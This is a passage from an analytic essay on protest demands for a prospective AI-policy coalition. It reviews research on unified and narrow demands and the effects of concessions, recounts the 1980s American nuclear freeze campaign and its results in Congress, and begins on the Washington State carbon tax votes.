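Dahl and colleagues add new data on mass movements since the 1940s, which they sorted by main demand: secession, more autonomy, a new government, a new regime or changes to institutions. Movements that wanted to remove the regime were more likely than others to have drawn over 500,000 people. The demand may have attracted the crowds, or movements may demand more as they grow. Dahl and colleagues write in their summary that broad demands are likely to mobilise more people, but in the chapter on demands, which is the better guide, they call the research inconclusive.

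They are more confident that movements succeed more often when their members come from across social divisions. A coalition can have a broad membership and still make only one demand.

### What a united message does

In *Crowd Cohesion and Protest Outcomes* (American Journal of Political Science), Mueller argues that politicians find a crowd with one message easier to understand and therefore more persuasive. To test this, Mueller used software to compare the reasons people gave for attending 97 protests in Europe and Latin America. When the reasons were more alike, the protesters were more likely to win a concession within three years, even after Mueller controlled for other variables.

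Mueller's way of measuring cohesion is a concern for anyone planning an incompletely theorised agreement. If a crowd of Team Human's followers explained why they had come, their reasons might vary as much as the creators' do, and Mueller's software might well score them as incoherent even though they had all made the same demand. The result therefore gives some support to agreeing on reasons, which is harder for an AI coalition than agreeing on a demand.

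Mueller also ran an experiment in South Africa that comes closer to the choice organisers face. People looked at pictures of a hypothetical protest in which Mueller had randomly varied how well the signs agreed with one another. The more the signs agreed, the more likely people were to say they would vote for a tax rise to give the protesters what they wanted, such as access to education. Because the variation was random, differences between real protest groups can't explain the result. But people only said how they would vote, and didn't have to pay the tax.

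Mueller's examples are two British protests from around 2010 and 2011. Take Back Parliament wanted a proportional voting system and got a national referendum. Occupy London wanted redistribution, clean energy, better health services and much else, and some members of Parliament said they could not tell what its supporters wanted. The 2010 election may also help explain the referendum, because it brought the Liberal Democrats, who had wanted electoral reform for decades, into a coalition government. The referendum did not offer a proportional system, and voters rejected the change on the ballot.

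Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed national and regional politicians in Belgium television news reports about a demonstration, edited so that the protesters seemed more or less worthy, united, numerous and committed. Numbers and unity most affected how important the politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they said they would do. The politicians stated these intentions just after watching a clip and did not have to cast a vote. Still, the experiment is the best evidence here on the people a coalition would lobby.

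A coalition can become less unified as it grows, because each organisation that joins brings its own message. A single demand is one way to stay both large and unified. Mueller suggests taking specific demands in turn, so that each protest has one theme and every issue is eventually covered. An AI coalition could march for liability this year and for limits on data centres the next, if the environmental groups trusted the others to join the second march.

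Chupaska also describes work in which Wang, Hayagreeva Rao and Sarah Soule found that groups in movements with very broad interests tend to splinter and take up causes far from their original one, which causes more internal division. This suggests that a coalition may face the same problem if it keeps adding to its list of demands.

Experts support clear goals more firmly than the evidence does. The academics who answered Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) named infighting and a lack of clear political objectives as the most important internal threats to a movement. Faunalytics' *What Makes A Successful Protest Movement?* summarises a review that rated nonviolence and the number of protesters among the most important factors, but listed a clear, consistent message among the factors with limited evidence behind them.

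### Who turns out for a small demand

A demand also has to attract supporters. In 2016, political scientists interviewed about 1,500 people in Gugulethu and Mitchells Plain, two townships in Cape Town. They asked people to imagine a problem with health care in their community, for which they could choose one of three marches. The narrowest march called for more doctors and nurses, another for the removal of corrupt politicians, and the broadest for a redistribution of wealth so that everyone had a fairer chance of good care.

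In the control group, 44 per cent chose the march for doctors and nurses, 31 per cent the one against corruption and 25 per cent the one for redistribution. The narrow demand was the most popular, but more than half chose one of the broader ones, even though everyone had heard about the same problem.

Before choosing, some people answered questions about a protest they remembered as a success, and others about one they remembered as a failure. Those who recalled a success were about 7 percentage points more likely than the control group to choose redistribution. Recalling a failure made no clear difference, perhaps because people in the townships already expected protests to fail.

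The researchers had expected that remembering a success would make people more confident that ambitious protests can work, but they found no good evidence of that. Instead, people became more likely to blame crime and poor services on the government or on inequality, and less likely to blame other residents.

The experiment used a hypothetical march and a temporary change of mood, and the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. The effect on how strongly people supported the redistribution march was in the same direction but fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment is still a reason to win something early and make sure supporters hear about it, because people who remember winning may want more.

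### After a government gives something

Leuschner and Hellmeier (2024), in *State Concessions and Protest Mobilization in Authoritarian Regimes*, found that each concession was associated with about 40 per cent more protests in the following week. In the short term, this contradicts what organisers who start with a small request often fear, that supporters will go home once they get it.

One study used 2,587 anti-government protests in 18 autocracies between 1991 and 2012. It divided the map into small squares and grouped protests in the same square into one episode if no more than a week separated each protest from the next, which gave 1,194 episodes. It then compared weeks with and without a government concession, adjusting for crowd size, violence on either side, the protesters' demands, and differences between places and years.

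Leuschner and Hellmeier count several government responses as concessions, including giving protesters everything they asked for, offering them something material, making a conciliatory statement, and giving a "neutral" response such as asking a third party to help settle the dispute. Governments met the demands in full at fewer than 2 per cent of the protests, and neutral responses were the most common type. The 40 per cent figure therefore mostly describes what people do after a gesture or a partial offer. Leuschner and Hellmeier had too few cases to say much about each type separately.

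A government may also concede because it expects the protests to continue, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. To address this, the study compared episodes before and after the first concession. Without controls, a concession was followed by about one extra protest in the next week. With controls, the estimate fell to about 0.4 of a protest and was much less certain. The effect is probably real, but the estimate is too uncertain to plan around an exact figure of 40 per cent.

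Leuschner and Hellmeier give two reasons why concessions might keep people protesting. Protesters' demands change as they meet one another, so an offer that would have satisfied them early on may not satisfy them later. They also have little reason to believe an autocrat's promises, so they keep marching to make sure the government delivers.

In Hong Kong in 2019, activists began by asking the government to withdraw a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. By the time it did, the activists had five demands, including popular elections and an investigation into police violence, and many feared that the authorities would bring the bill back. The protests continued. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law, and by May 2022, according to Dahl and colleagues, the authorities had arrested more than 10,000 people for protest-related offences.

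This is mildly encouraging for a coalition that wants to begin with a small request. Supporters probably won't disappear the week after a partial win, and if the township experiment's findings hold, some will become more ambitious. In Nepal, each concession in the previous week more than doubled the odds that the government would make one to the next group. Vüllers and Schwarz attribute this to the difficulty of justifying concessions to some groups and not others. Another possible explanation is that the government was weaker in some weeks.

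But officials can read the same research, and a senator who expects a small concession to lead to larger crowds with larger demands has a reason not to make one. Organisers could reduce this problem by saying in advance what they will do if they win, such as ending a strike, and then doing it.

It's also uncertain how far the finding applies outside autocracies. Leuschner and Hellmeier think that voters in a democracy have less reason to keep protesting, because they can punish a broken promise at the next election. But the public can't vote out the head of an AI company for breaking a promise to slow down, so a coalition that wins a voluntary promise from a company would have the same reason to keep up the pressure as protesters in an autocracy.

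Earlier studies gave mixed results on whether concessions increase protest. Karen Rasler found that a mixture of concessions and repression increased opposition activity during the Iranian revolution. María Inclán found no increase in protest after procedural concessions to the Zapatistas in Mexico, and Sarah Hummel found that concessions in Kyrgyzstan stopped protests from spreading. Nearly all of this evidence concerns the short run, but an AI treaty would take years to negotiate.

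### Three traps

**The best demand depends on its value as well as its odds.** Governments grant small demands more often partly because those demands change less. Suppose officials grant a modest demand 10 times in 100 and a large one 4 times in 100, roughly the gap in Nepal. The modest demand is the better choice only if winning it is worth more than two-fifths as much as winning the large one. For someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, labels on AI content are worth far less than two-fifths as much as an enforced slowdown. An illustrator who is losing commissions might value the labels more, so coalition members who agree on the odds can still disagree about which demand to make.

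That sum also wrongly gives no value to failed demands. The Townsend Movement, which began in 1934, wanted the US government to pay every American aged 60 or over $200 a month. It never won this, but it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935, which gave older Americans financial help, according to the textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements*. A study that measured only whether the movement won its demand would record a defeat.

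**Groups choose demands they expect to win.** A union that hears a ministry is ready to pay compensation will ask for it. The ministry's willingness then explains both the modest demand and the victory, and a group that made the same demand without the union's contacts might get nothing. Conversely, weak groups may ask for little because they are weak, which would make small demands look less successful than they are. Vüllers and Schwarz compared protests within the same district and controlled for the type of organisation, but could not observe what a minister had privately told a union leader beforehand.

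The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against blocking state AI laws may be an example. A demand that 99 senators supported was probably winnable before anyone built a coalition around it, so the opponents' focus on a single demand may not explain the result.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who sees which message. Unlike the studies of real protests, they measure opinions and intentions rather than what governments did.

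Unity, narrowness and specificity are different things. A crowd in which every placard reads "Freeze AI Now" is united behind a very broad demand. People who all want a two-year moratorium on data centres in one county share a narrow, specific demand but may disagree about everything else.

Researchers often treat narrow, specific and unified demands as the same thing. The minimalist category in Nepal included small, definite requests such as compensation, but also general complaints that called for no particular action, because a government can answer a vague complaint with a vague reply that requires little of it. The Nepalese result therefore supports asking for less but not asking more precisely, and some of the advantage may have come from vagueness. Steedly and Foley likewise treated "specific and limited" goals as one quality. Gamson counted issues, which is a separate measure, since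 a ban on superintelligence is a single issue but also one of the most intense demands in AI politics.

None of these studies measured specificity by itself. The closest evidence is Cress and Snow's study of 15 organisations that campaigned for homeless people. All the successful ones clearly explained the problem and what should be done about it. That is encouraging for advocates of clear demands, but the sample is small, and the clear explanations may have come from being well run rather than caused the success.

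### Which study bears on which variable

| Study | Variable | What the researchers measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamson's 53 American groups | Scope, as number of issues | Acceptance and new advantages | Single-issue groups did better in simple comparisons |
| Steedly and Foley | Specificity and intensity, combined | Success of the same 53 groups | Specific and limited goals helped, but ranked fourth |
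| Piazza and Wang, nuclear power | Scope, as number of grievances | Concessions from targets | One common grievance did best |
| Vüllers and Schwarz | Mainly intensity, mixed with vagueness | Concessions before a protest | Smaller demands gained about 6 percentage points |
| Dahl and colleagues | Type of very large demand | Campaign success and size | Rates differ, but the cause is unknown |
| Mueller, 97 protests | Unity of motives | Concessions within three years | More unity, more concessions |
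| Mueller, experiment | Unity of message | Willingness to vote for a tax rise | More unity, more support |
| Wouters and Walgrave | Apparent unity of protesters | Belgian politicians' views and intentions | Unity and numbers persuaded most |
| Township experiment | Scope and intensity | Choice of a hypothetical march | Remembering a success raised support for the broadest march |
| Leuschner and Hellmeier | None: the effect of concessions | Protests in the following week | About 40 per cent more per concession |

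None of these studies tested a demand about AI, but a researcher could do so fairly cheaply by copying the Belgian experiment. Legislators would watch the same news report of the same crowd, with one thing changed at a time: whether the placards carried the same demand, whether the demand was for a pause or a permanent ban, and whether it included a threshold that an inspector could check.

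## What the nuclear freeze campaign won with one demand

The organisers who called for an AI freeze in 2026 modelled their campaign on the American nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s. For several years, hundreds of very different organisations asked the same two governments for the same thing, which makes the nuclear campaign one of the fullest tests of a unifying demand on record. Voters approved the freeze almost everywhere it was on the ballot. The House of Representatives then endorsed a non-binding version, and no president adopted it. Historians still disagree about how much the campaign changed American policy.

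### The Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race

Randall Forsberg started as a typist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, where she learned that test ban talks had broken down because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three. She wondered why they hadn't compromised on five (Martin 2011, *Calling to Halt*).

By 1979 American peace groups were already asking for different halts. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, wanted the United States to freeze on its own, and a coalition called Mobilization for Survival wanted a three-year moratorium that covered nuclear power as well as weapons. Forsberg first suggested that they unite behind two goals, a nuclear freeze and an end to military intervention abroad. By December she had dropped the second. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*,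 she told Mobilization for Survival that month that if activists asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

In April 1980, Randall Forsberg's institute and three peace groups published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". The four-page document asked the United States and the Soviet Union for a "mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons" and of the missiles and new aircraft meant to carry them.

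Forsberg made the demand bilateral so that it would appeal to people outside the peace movement. The goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people", she said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. A one-sided halt would have let opponents say that America was disarming while the Soviets carried on. She also objected to campaigns about single weapons because their supporters were asking only America to give something up. The Call, as Lovely quotes it, said these campaigns consisted of "unilateral measures".

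Forsberg also had technical reasons for covering everything. If a treaty stopped one missile, designers could move on to the next, so a partial freeze might speed up the race in whatever it still allowed. In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, she argued that a halt had to cover production, testing and deployment together so that satellites and inspectors could check it. It's easier to detect that a country has tested a missile than to prove that it tested a banned kind.

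The demand was easy to state but broad. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 50,000 nuclear weapons and planned to build 20,000 more. A freeze would have stopped them from making uranium and plutonium for weapons, testing warheads, and building new nuclear missiles and bombers. According to Reason's *Nuclear Freeze?* (1982), the United States would have had to give up the MX, Trident II and cruise missiles and the B-1 and Stealth bombers.

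Forsberg's proposal would have let each side repair its existing weapons and replace them with identical ones. Aircraft that could carry both conventional and nuclear bombs were harder to cover, and she suggested several approaches, including leaving out the planes and counting only the warheads. But according to the National Academies' 1985 study *The Nuclear Freeze*, the campaign never settled on one authoritative, detailed version of the freeze, and the resolutions that activists put to voters differed in scope.

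### From three districts to a third of the electorate

Forsberg and a fellow activist, George Sommaripa, drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would win over peace groups, then major interest groups, then middle America, and only then enter electoral politics. Activists in western Massachusetts didn't wait. Led by Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for refusing to cooperate with the Vietnam draft, they put a freeze question on the November 1980 ballot in three state senate districts. This dismayed the campaign's leaders, but 59 per cent of voters said yes and the freeze carried 59 of 62 towns. On the same day, Ronald Reagan, who had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated, won the presidency. Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities that voted for Reagan.

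In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a nuclear freeze. On 12 June, marchers filled Central Park in New York for what was then the largest political rally in American history, with about 750,000 people by Martin's estimate and nearly a million by Wittner's. The campaign also delivered 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the United Nations.

That autumn ten states put the question to their voters, and so did Washington, DC, and 37 individual cities or counties. Together these places had about a third of the American electorate. The freeze won in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. Far fewer than a third of Americans voted on it. The Kroc Institute puts the number at more than 18 million, with 60 per cent in favour.

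Support in the polls was even higher and barely changed under attack. In six polls in 1982 and five in 1983, support averaged around 72 per cent and opposition around 20. Between the two sets of polls, in November 1982, Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate the campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee answered that the FBI and CIA had no evidence that the Soviets directed it. The bilateral wording probably helped, because it was hard to portray a freeze that also bound the Soviets as a gift to them. But the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev helped critics by calling for a freeze himself in May 1982.

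Endorsements came from well beyond the peace movement. By Wittner's count they included the American Nurses Association, the US Conference of Mayors, one or both houses of 23 state legislatures, and 25 national unions and the AFL-CIO, although organised labour had been rather hawkish for most of the Cold War. All the major religious bodies except the fundamentalist denominations backed the freeze. The evangelical preacher Jerry Falwell ran newspaper advertisements against "freezeniks", but a Gallup poll that Maar cites found that evangelicals favoured the freeze by more than three to one.

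The Catholic bishops' pastoral letter on nuclear arms called for a halt to the arms race but didn't use the word "freeze". Cortright (2024) recalls in *Peace Movements and Policy* that some activists considered this a setback. But the bishops went on opposing Reagan's nuclear build-up, and their refusal to use the slogan seems to have done the movement very little harm.

The demand also won support abroad. In December 1982 the UN General Assembly passed two freeze resolutions by wide margins, according to Waging Nonviolence. A year later it adopted a Soviet version by 84 votes to 19, with the United States voting against and 17 countries abstaining.

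Good wording alone does not explain this success, because the wording had been there since April 1980 and hardly anyone noticed it until the Massachusetts vote. Reagan's officials then frightened people. One defence official said that everybody would survive a nuclear war if there were enough shovels to go around. Millions of people suddenly wanted a clear demand, and Forsberg already had one. The National Academies study lists the simple language as one cause among several, alongside fear of the Soviet Union, the administration's remarks about surviving a nuclear war and its slowness to open talks.

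### What the campaign left out

Activists at the first national conference, held in Washington in March 1981, disagreed about the purpose of the freeze. Some saw it as worthwhile arms control in itself. Others, including Forsberg, saw it as a winnable first battle that would open up an argument about militarism in general. The second group had good reason to raise American interventions in the Third World as well, but that would have driven off many of the moderates the campaign hoped to recruit. The conference chose to stick to the freeze. Forsberg said she wanted the movement to be "very middle class", and the organisers turned down offers of East Coast office space and set up in St Louis.

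That choice may have decided California's ballot measure on the freeze. Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman who helped to run the campaign for it, added a promise that the United States would verify Soviet compliance. He also removed a passage about moving weapons money to social programmes, because polls suggested it might cost close to 10 per cent of the vote. The measure passed by 52 per cent to 48, so it would have failed if the passage had cost even half that much. This is the best evidence from the freeze campaign for leaving things out, though it relies on poll answers about a text that never went to a vote.

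Campaigners still used military spending as a reason to support the freeze. The slogan of the Central Park march was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs". In Lincoln, Nebraska, activists linked military spending to cuts in farm programmes. The West Virginia campaign produced a "Jobs with Peace" budget for a poor state that got little Pentagon money. This was an incompletely theorised agreement that worked, because local groups could make the same request and give whatever reasons made sense to their neighbours.

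Other people thought the demand itself was too small. One of them, who later wrote about the campaign for Waging Nonviolence, spent days or weeks at a time in a county jail for protesting at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had designed half of the American nuclear arsenal. The Livermore protesters were wary of a campaign that seemed more interested in halting the arms race than in abolishing nuclear weapons. They also thought that the United States, having invented the weapons, should dismantle its own whatever the Soviets did. Thirty years later, the writer had come to think that the freeze mattered because it changed the public's mind. A reader disagreed in the comments, arguing that the campaign had taught Americans to accept arms control in place of disarmament, and that newspapers which once took unilateral disarmament seriously now treated it as a fantasy.

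Martin makes two further criticisms. The campaign avoided connecting the arms race to Cold War interventions, which left Central America to a smaller, more radical movement and left the campaign's own supporters without much of a larger argument. It also had no militant wing, so politicians could ignore the moderates without having to face a more militant group. This second criticism relies on the radical flank effect and is plausible, but events in Europe count against it. Women camped outside the Greenham Common air base in England for years and blockaded it, and millions marched across the continent, but NATO still began deploying its new missiles in 1983.

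Leaving an issue out doesn't stop opponents from raising it. In December 1982 an anonymous letter circulated in the White House on how to handle the Catholic bishops. It noted that they were divided between the freeze and abortion, and urged Reagan to stress his opposition to abortion to win back Catholic voters. Some conservative Catholics also compared the two issues in public. A contributing editor of the *National Catholic Register* pointed out that nuclear war had killed nobody since 1945, while abortions took place every minute.

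The movement's successors have put back some of what it removed. In June 2025 the Arms Control Association (2025) published a new call for a mutual and verifiable halt. Its signatories also support disarmament and want the savings spent on human needs, including the health damage that eight decades of weapons testing and production have caused. Nobody has put this longer text to a referendum, so we can't tell from it whether Willens was too cautious.

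### The strategic objection

Most of the freeze's critics objected to it because they thought it would make nuclear war more likely, not because it was simple. Partisan Review (1986) summarises the columnist Charles Krauthammer's view that the freeze was a sentiment, not a plan, and would defeat its own purposes. In his view, it would weaken deterrence when its supporters wanted safety, delay arms control when they wanted quick action, and remove the leverage that might bring about real reductions. When the AI campaigners adopted the freeze as their model, Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, revived Krauthammer's description of it as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

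A freeze preserves whatever balance exists on the day it starts, so it is only as good as that balance. In the previous ten years the Soviet Union had deployed three new types of land-based intercontinental missile, and the United States had deployed none. Critics believed that Soviet missiles could already destroy many American ones in their silos. A freeze would have forbidden the American remedies, such as a mobile missile that would be harder to hit. In Europe the Soviets had about 600 intermediate-range missiles that could strike American allies, and the Americans had nothing comparable.

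The gap might then have widened. Forsberg's freeze covered nuclear weapons but not radar, anti-aircraft missiles or anti-submarine equipment. The Soviets could have kept improving these while American bombers and submarines stayed as they were. In a crisis, a Soviet leader might eventually have thought that a first strike could succeed. And if Moscow was content with the frozen balance, it would have had no reason to agree to the reductions that were supposed to follow.

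Some critics opposed the freeze even though they rejected Reagan's view of the nuclear balance. They thought negotiators would need years to agree on definitions and inspections while the arms race continued, and that the SALT II treaty, which both sides had already signed, would at least have required significant cuts in Soviet forces. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called the freeze a false answer to real problems and disputed its supporters' claims about parity and verification.

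Supporters replied that the forces were roughly equal overall, since the Soviets had more missiles but the United States had more warheads, more bombers and a large lead in cruise missiles. They also saw the danger of a first strike as a reason for a freeze. *The Nuclear Freeze* (Feiveson and von Hippel, 1983) argued that weapons accurate enough to destroy missiles in their silos were the ones that had to stop. It quoted a 1980 report from President Carter to Congress, which warned that the Soviets might respond to such weapons with a launch-on-warning policy, under which a country fires as soon as it thinks an attack is coming. A false alarm could then start a war. A ban on missile tests would also have made both sides gradually less sure that a first strike would work.

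Freeze supporters were right that the B-52 bombers delivered in the early 1960s could stay in service into the next century, and the US Air Force still flies them. But critics worried mainly about whether ageing bombers could get past new defences, and nobody ever tested that against the Soviet Union.

The objection mattered politically because much of the public shared its premise. One New York Times/CBS poll found 72 per cent in favour of a freeze, but the figures roughly reversed when the question included the assumption that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. People could support the freeze without knowing about missiles, but whether it was a good idea depended on facts about the missiles. Reagan, who said the Soviets had a "definite margin of superiority", spoke with the authority of someone who had seen the secret figures.

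Some sympathisers saw the freeze much as Krauthammer described it. The New York Review of Books called the demand more a metaphor for public unease than a procedural proposal. Several supporters of the SALT treaties shared the critics' doubts but endorsed the freeze anyway to push Reagan into negotiations. It had serious gaps as a draft treaty, but they mattered little to people who only wanted both governments to negotiate.

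### What Congress did with it

The campaign had planned to stay out of Congress until it had built support around the country. Truthout's *Reviving the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* notes that politicians were a little too eager and acted first. On 10 March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy, who was considering a run for president, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution, and Representatives Edward Markey and Silvio Conte introduced the same text in the House.

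The Kennedy-Hatfield resolution was weaker than Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". Forsberg wanted an immediate freeze, while the resolution asked the American and Soviet governments to "decide when and how to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze". It was also non-binding, so a vote for it did not stop any weapons.

Reagan backed a rival resolution from Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner that proposed a freeze only after both sides had cut their forces to equal and much lower levels. Activists called this the "phony freeze". In a 1982 memo that Maar found in Reagan's presidential library, White House aide James Cicconi argued that the administration could not co-opt any significant part of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language".

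On 5 August 1982 the House rejected the freeze by 204 votes to 202 and passed a version that put reductions first. The November elections brought about two dozen more supporters, and on 4 May 1983 the House approved a freeze by 278 to 149. By then opponents had spent weeks attaching amendments, and the text had grown from 16 lines to 152. One amendment limited the freeze to weapons whose verification both sides could agree on. Another would end the freeze if reductions didn't follow within a set time. Others protected American weapons research and told negotiators to preserve the country's ability to defend freedom. The House also added air defences, which answered one strategic objection but would have made a treaty much harder to negotiate.

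Both sides claimed victory. Representative Leon Panetta told his colleagues that "you can interpret anything you want in this resolution". Within weeks the House and Senate approved money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that any real freeze would have banned. Some members voted for both the resolution and the missile.

In the Senate, moderates offered an alternative called the build-down, under which each side would retire two old warheads for every new one. This compromise allowed new weapons while reducing the total, and it let senators vote against the freeze and still support a plan to cut warheads.

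| Date | Body | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 August 1982 | House | A freeze, then reductions | Lost, 202–204 |
| 4 May 1983 | House | The amended freeze | Passed, 278–149 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate | Setting aside Kennedy's freeze amendment | Passed, 58–40 |
| Autumn 1983 | Senate | Setting aside the build-down | Failed, 13–84, after which its sponsors withdrew it |
| August 1986 | House | Ending money for nuclear tests above one kiloton | Passed, 234–155 |
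| 1992 | Senate | A nine-month halt to tests, and none after 1996 | Passed, 68–26, and became law |

In December 1983 the campaign's national conference decided to move beyond symbolic votes and ask Congress to cut off money for testing warheads, and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviets stopped too. This demand could bind the government, and anyone could check whether it was met. The National Academies study reports that the demand split the freeze's supporters in Congress and reduced their number, because members could no longer vote for both the freeze and the MX missile.

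The movement took a vague text and a precise one to the same Congress, and the vague one was more popular. This is about as close as the campaign's history comes to a test of specificity, but it isn't a clean comparison, because in September the Soviets had shot down a South Korean airliner, which hurt every proposal for cooperation with them. The campaign also lost less by being precise than it seemed to, since a supporter who would vote for new missiles wasn't much use to it.

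All the leading Democratic candidates for president endorsed the freeze in 1984. The party's platform promised temporary moratoriums on several kinds of weapon from the new president's first day, followed by negotiations on a full freeze. Reagan beat the Democratic nominee, Walter Mondale, by a wide margin. Reagan's language had frightened people in 1981, but since 1982 he had been saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight, which opponents nicknamed Star Wars. Maar argues that the plan took away the campaign's momentum by letting Reagan promise that nuclear weapons would become obsolete.

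News coverage declined after 1983 and the campaign shrank. In 1987 it merged with SANE, an older disarmament group, and the combined organisation later became Peace Action.

### Narrower demands that became law

The movement's binding victories came from the kind of campaign that Forsberg had rejected. The original MX plan called for 200 missiles on mobile launchers across 25,000 square miles of Utah and Nevada. Ranchers, taxpayers' groups, Native American communities and the Mormon church joined the peace groups in opposing it. The government abandoned the mobile launchers, and Congress eventually cut the number of missiles to 50. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, claimed that no modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation until Congress withheld production money for the MX in December 1982.

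The fight over nuclear tests took longer. Congress voted to halt them in 1992, and President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed the law. Its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that included $500 million for a scientific project in Texas, his home state. In December 2025 the Kroc Institute reported that an informal test ban had held ever since.

Cortright, who took part in these campaigns, thinks they were compatible with the freeze. The groups that fought the MX also supported the freeze, and their lobbyists had influence in Washington because they could call on thousands of voters in a member's district. On this view, the freeze's broad demand recruited many of the voters that the narrower campaigns relied on.

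That seems right, with two reservations. Opponents of the MX in Utah and Nevada would have fought it even without Forsberg's campaign. And by 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, so the main argument for continuing to test had become much weaker.

### Whether it moved Reagan

The campaign worried the White House. David Gergen, the communications director, later said that officials saw it as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Robert McFarlane, who became national security adviser, chaired a group drawn from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies to oppose it. In April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, Reagan told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." In autumn 1983 he told George Shultz, the secretary of state, that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader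 and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

Wittner uses these events to make the strongest case for the movement. He argues that public pressure changed what Reagan said and then what he wanted, and that Reagan gained a partner when Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Gorbachev met leaders of the Western peace movements and credited antiwar organisations with influencing his thinking. In 1987 the two signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated an entire class of missiles. Cortright stresses that Reagan softened his language before Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev can't be the whole explanation. At a Wilson Center event, a former editor of the State Department's diplomatic records and a retired arms negotiator broadly accepted Wittner's account, though both disagreed with him on some points.

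Other historians think Reagan came to favor nuclear disarmament on his own. According to Maar, who disagrees with them, Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson present Reagan as having long hated nuclear weapons and personally sought to abolish them. If they are right, his remark to Shultz reflected his convictions and not the effect of the protests, although he did mention the political heat when he made it. A third account credits the arms build-up with ending the Cold War. George Bush, in a remark quoted by ZNetwork, said that the Russians "couldn't keep up", and that if Americans had listened to "all those nuclear freezers" the Cold War would still be going on.

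Europeans also deserve some of the credit for Reagan's talks with the Soviets. In a recollection quoted by History News Network, Reagan said his first secretary of state wanted early talks partly because of concern in West Germany and other European countries. Reagan committed himself to negotiations in May 1981, after a visit from the West German chancellor, when the American freeze campaign still consisted of a handful of local votes.

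In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a forum post about precedents for AI protest, Harrison (2023) estimated that the protests raised the probability of Reagan's shift by 20 to 40 percentage points, and of the treaties that followed by 5 to 15. If the treaties would have had an even chance without any protest, for example, they had a 55 to 65 per cent chance with it. Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, acknowledges that these figures are a personal judgement after a few hours' reading on each case. The evidence behind them is largely the same set of Reagan quotations that Wittner uses, so they don't add independent support. The second range is rightly lower, because a treaty needed a willing Soviet leader and the American protesters had much less influence over that.

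Meyer, a scholar of social movements, concludes that the antinuclear movements made the arms race a little less threatening but got much less than they asked for. The available evidence supports that judgement more than it supports Wittner's claim that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s. The United States did stop testing and developing new weapons around then, but the Cold War had just ended.

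The INF Treaty is the hardest case to assign, because it can support either side. Krauthammer's point about leverage looks strong. The Americans began deploying missiles in Europe in 1983, despite the protests, and four years later both countries gave theirs up. If a freeze had taken effect in 1982, the Soviets would have kept about 600 missiles and the Americans would have had none to trade for them. Cortright answers that the European marchers had carried placards against both countries' missiles, so the treaty gave them what they had asked for. Gorbachev was also willing to act without a trade. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and the Americans went on testing for another seven years.

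## What climate coalitions won with narrow and broad demands

The nuclear freeze campaign kept the same demand for about four years. Since the late 1980s, different climate coalitions have asked for a carbon tax, a cap on emissions, an end to new oil fields and a limit on global warming. Some of these demands came from a few economists looking for a demand that few people would oppose, and others from large alliances that negotiated for months, but neither method has worked reliably.

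### Two carbon votes in Washington State

In November 2016, voters in Washington State rejected Initiative 732, which would have created the first state carbon tax in the United States. According to Ballotpedia's *Washington Carbon Emission Tax (2016)*, the tax would have started at $15 per metric ton of emissions in July 2017, risen to $25 a year later, and then increased by 3.5 per cent plus inflation each year until it reached $100. The state would have returned the revenue, mostly by cutting the sales tax by one percentage point. Yoram Bauman, an economist who helped write the measure, hoped that a tax that did not enlarge the government would appeal to conservatives as well as environmentalists.

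Many of Washington state's climate campaigners refused to support its carbon tax initiative. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Washington state's carbon tax initiative was defeated* explained that they mostly accepted the idea of a carbon tax but objected to how the state would use the projected $2.2 billion in revenue. Environmental justice groups also complained that nobody had included communities of colour in the drafting. The Sierra Club's Washington chapter agreed, saying the drafters had overlooked those communities' need for green jobs, public transport and housing (quoted in Eos' *Carbon Tax Initiative Fails in Washington State*). Other left-leaning groups called the measure a "false solution" that would hurt the poor, Peninsula Daily News reported. Inside Climate News' *Washington State Voters Reject Nation's First Carbon Tax* noted that the Sierra Club ended up on the same side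 as the fossil-fuel industry.

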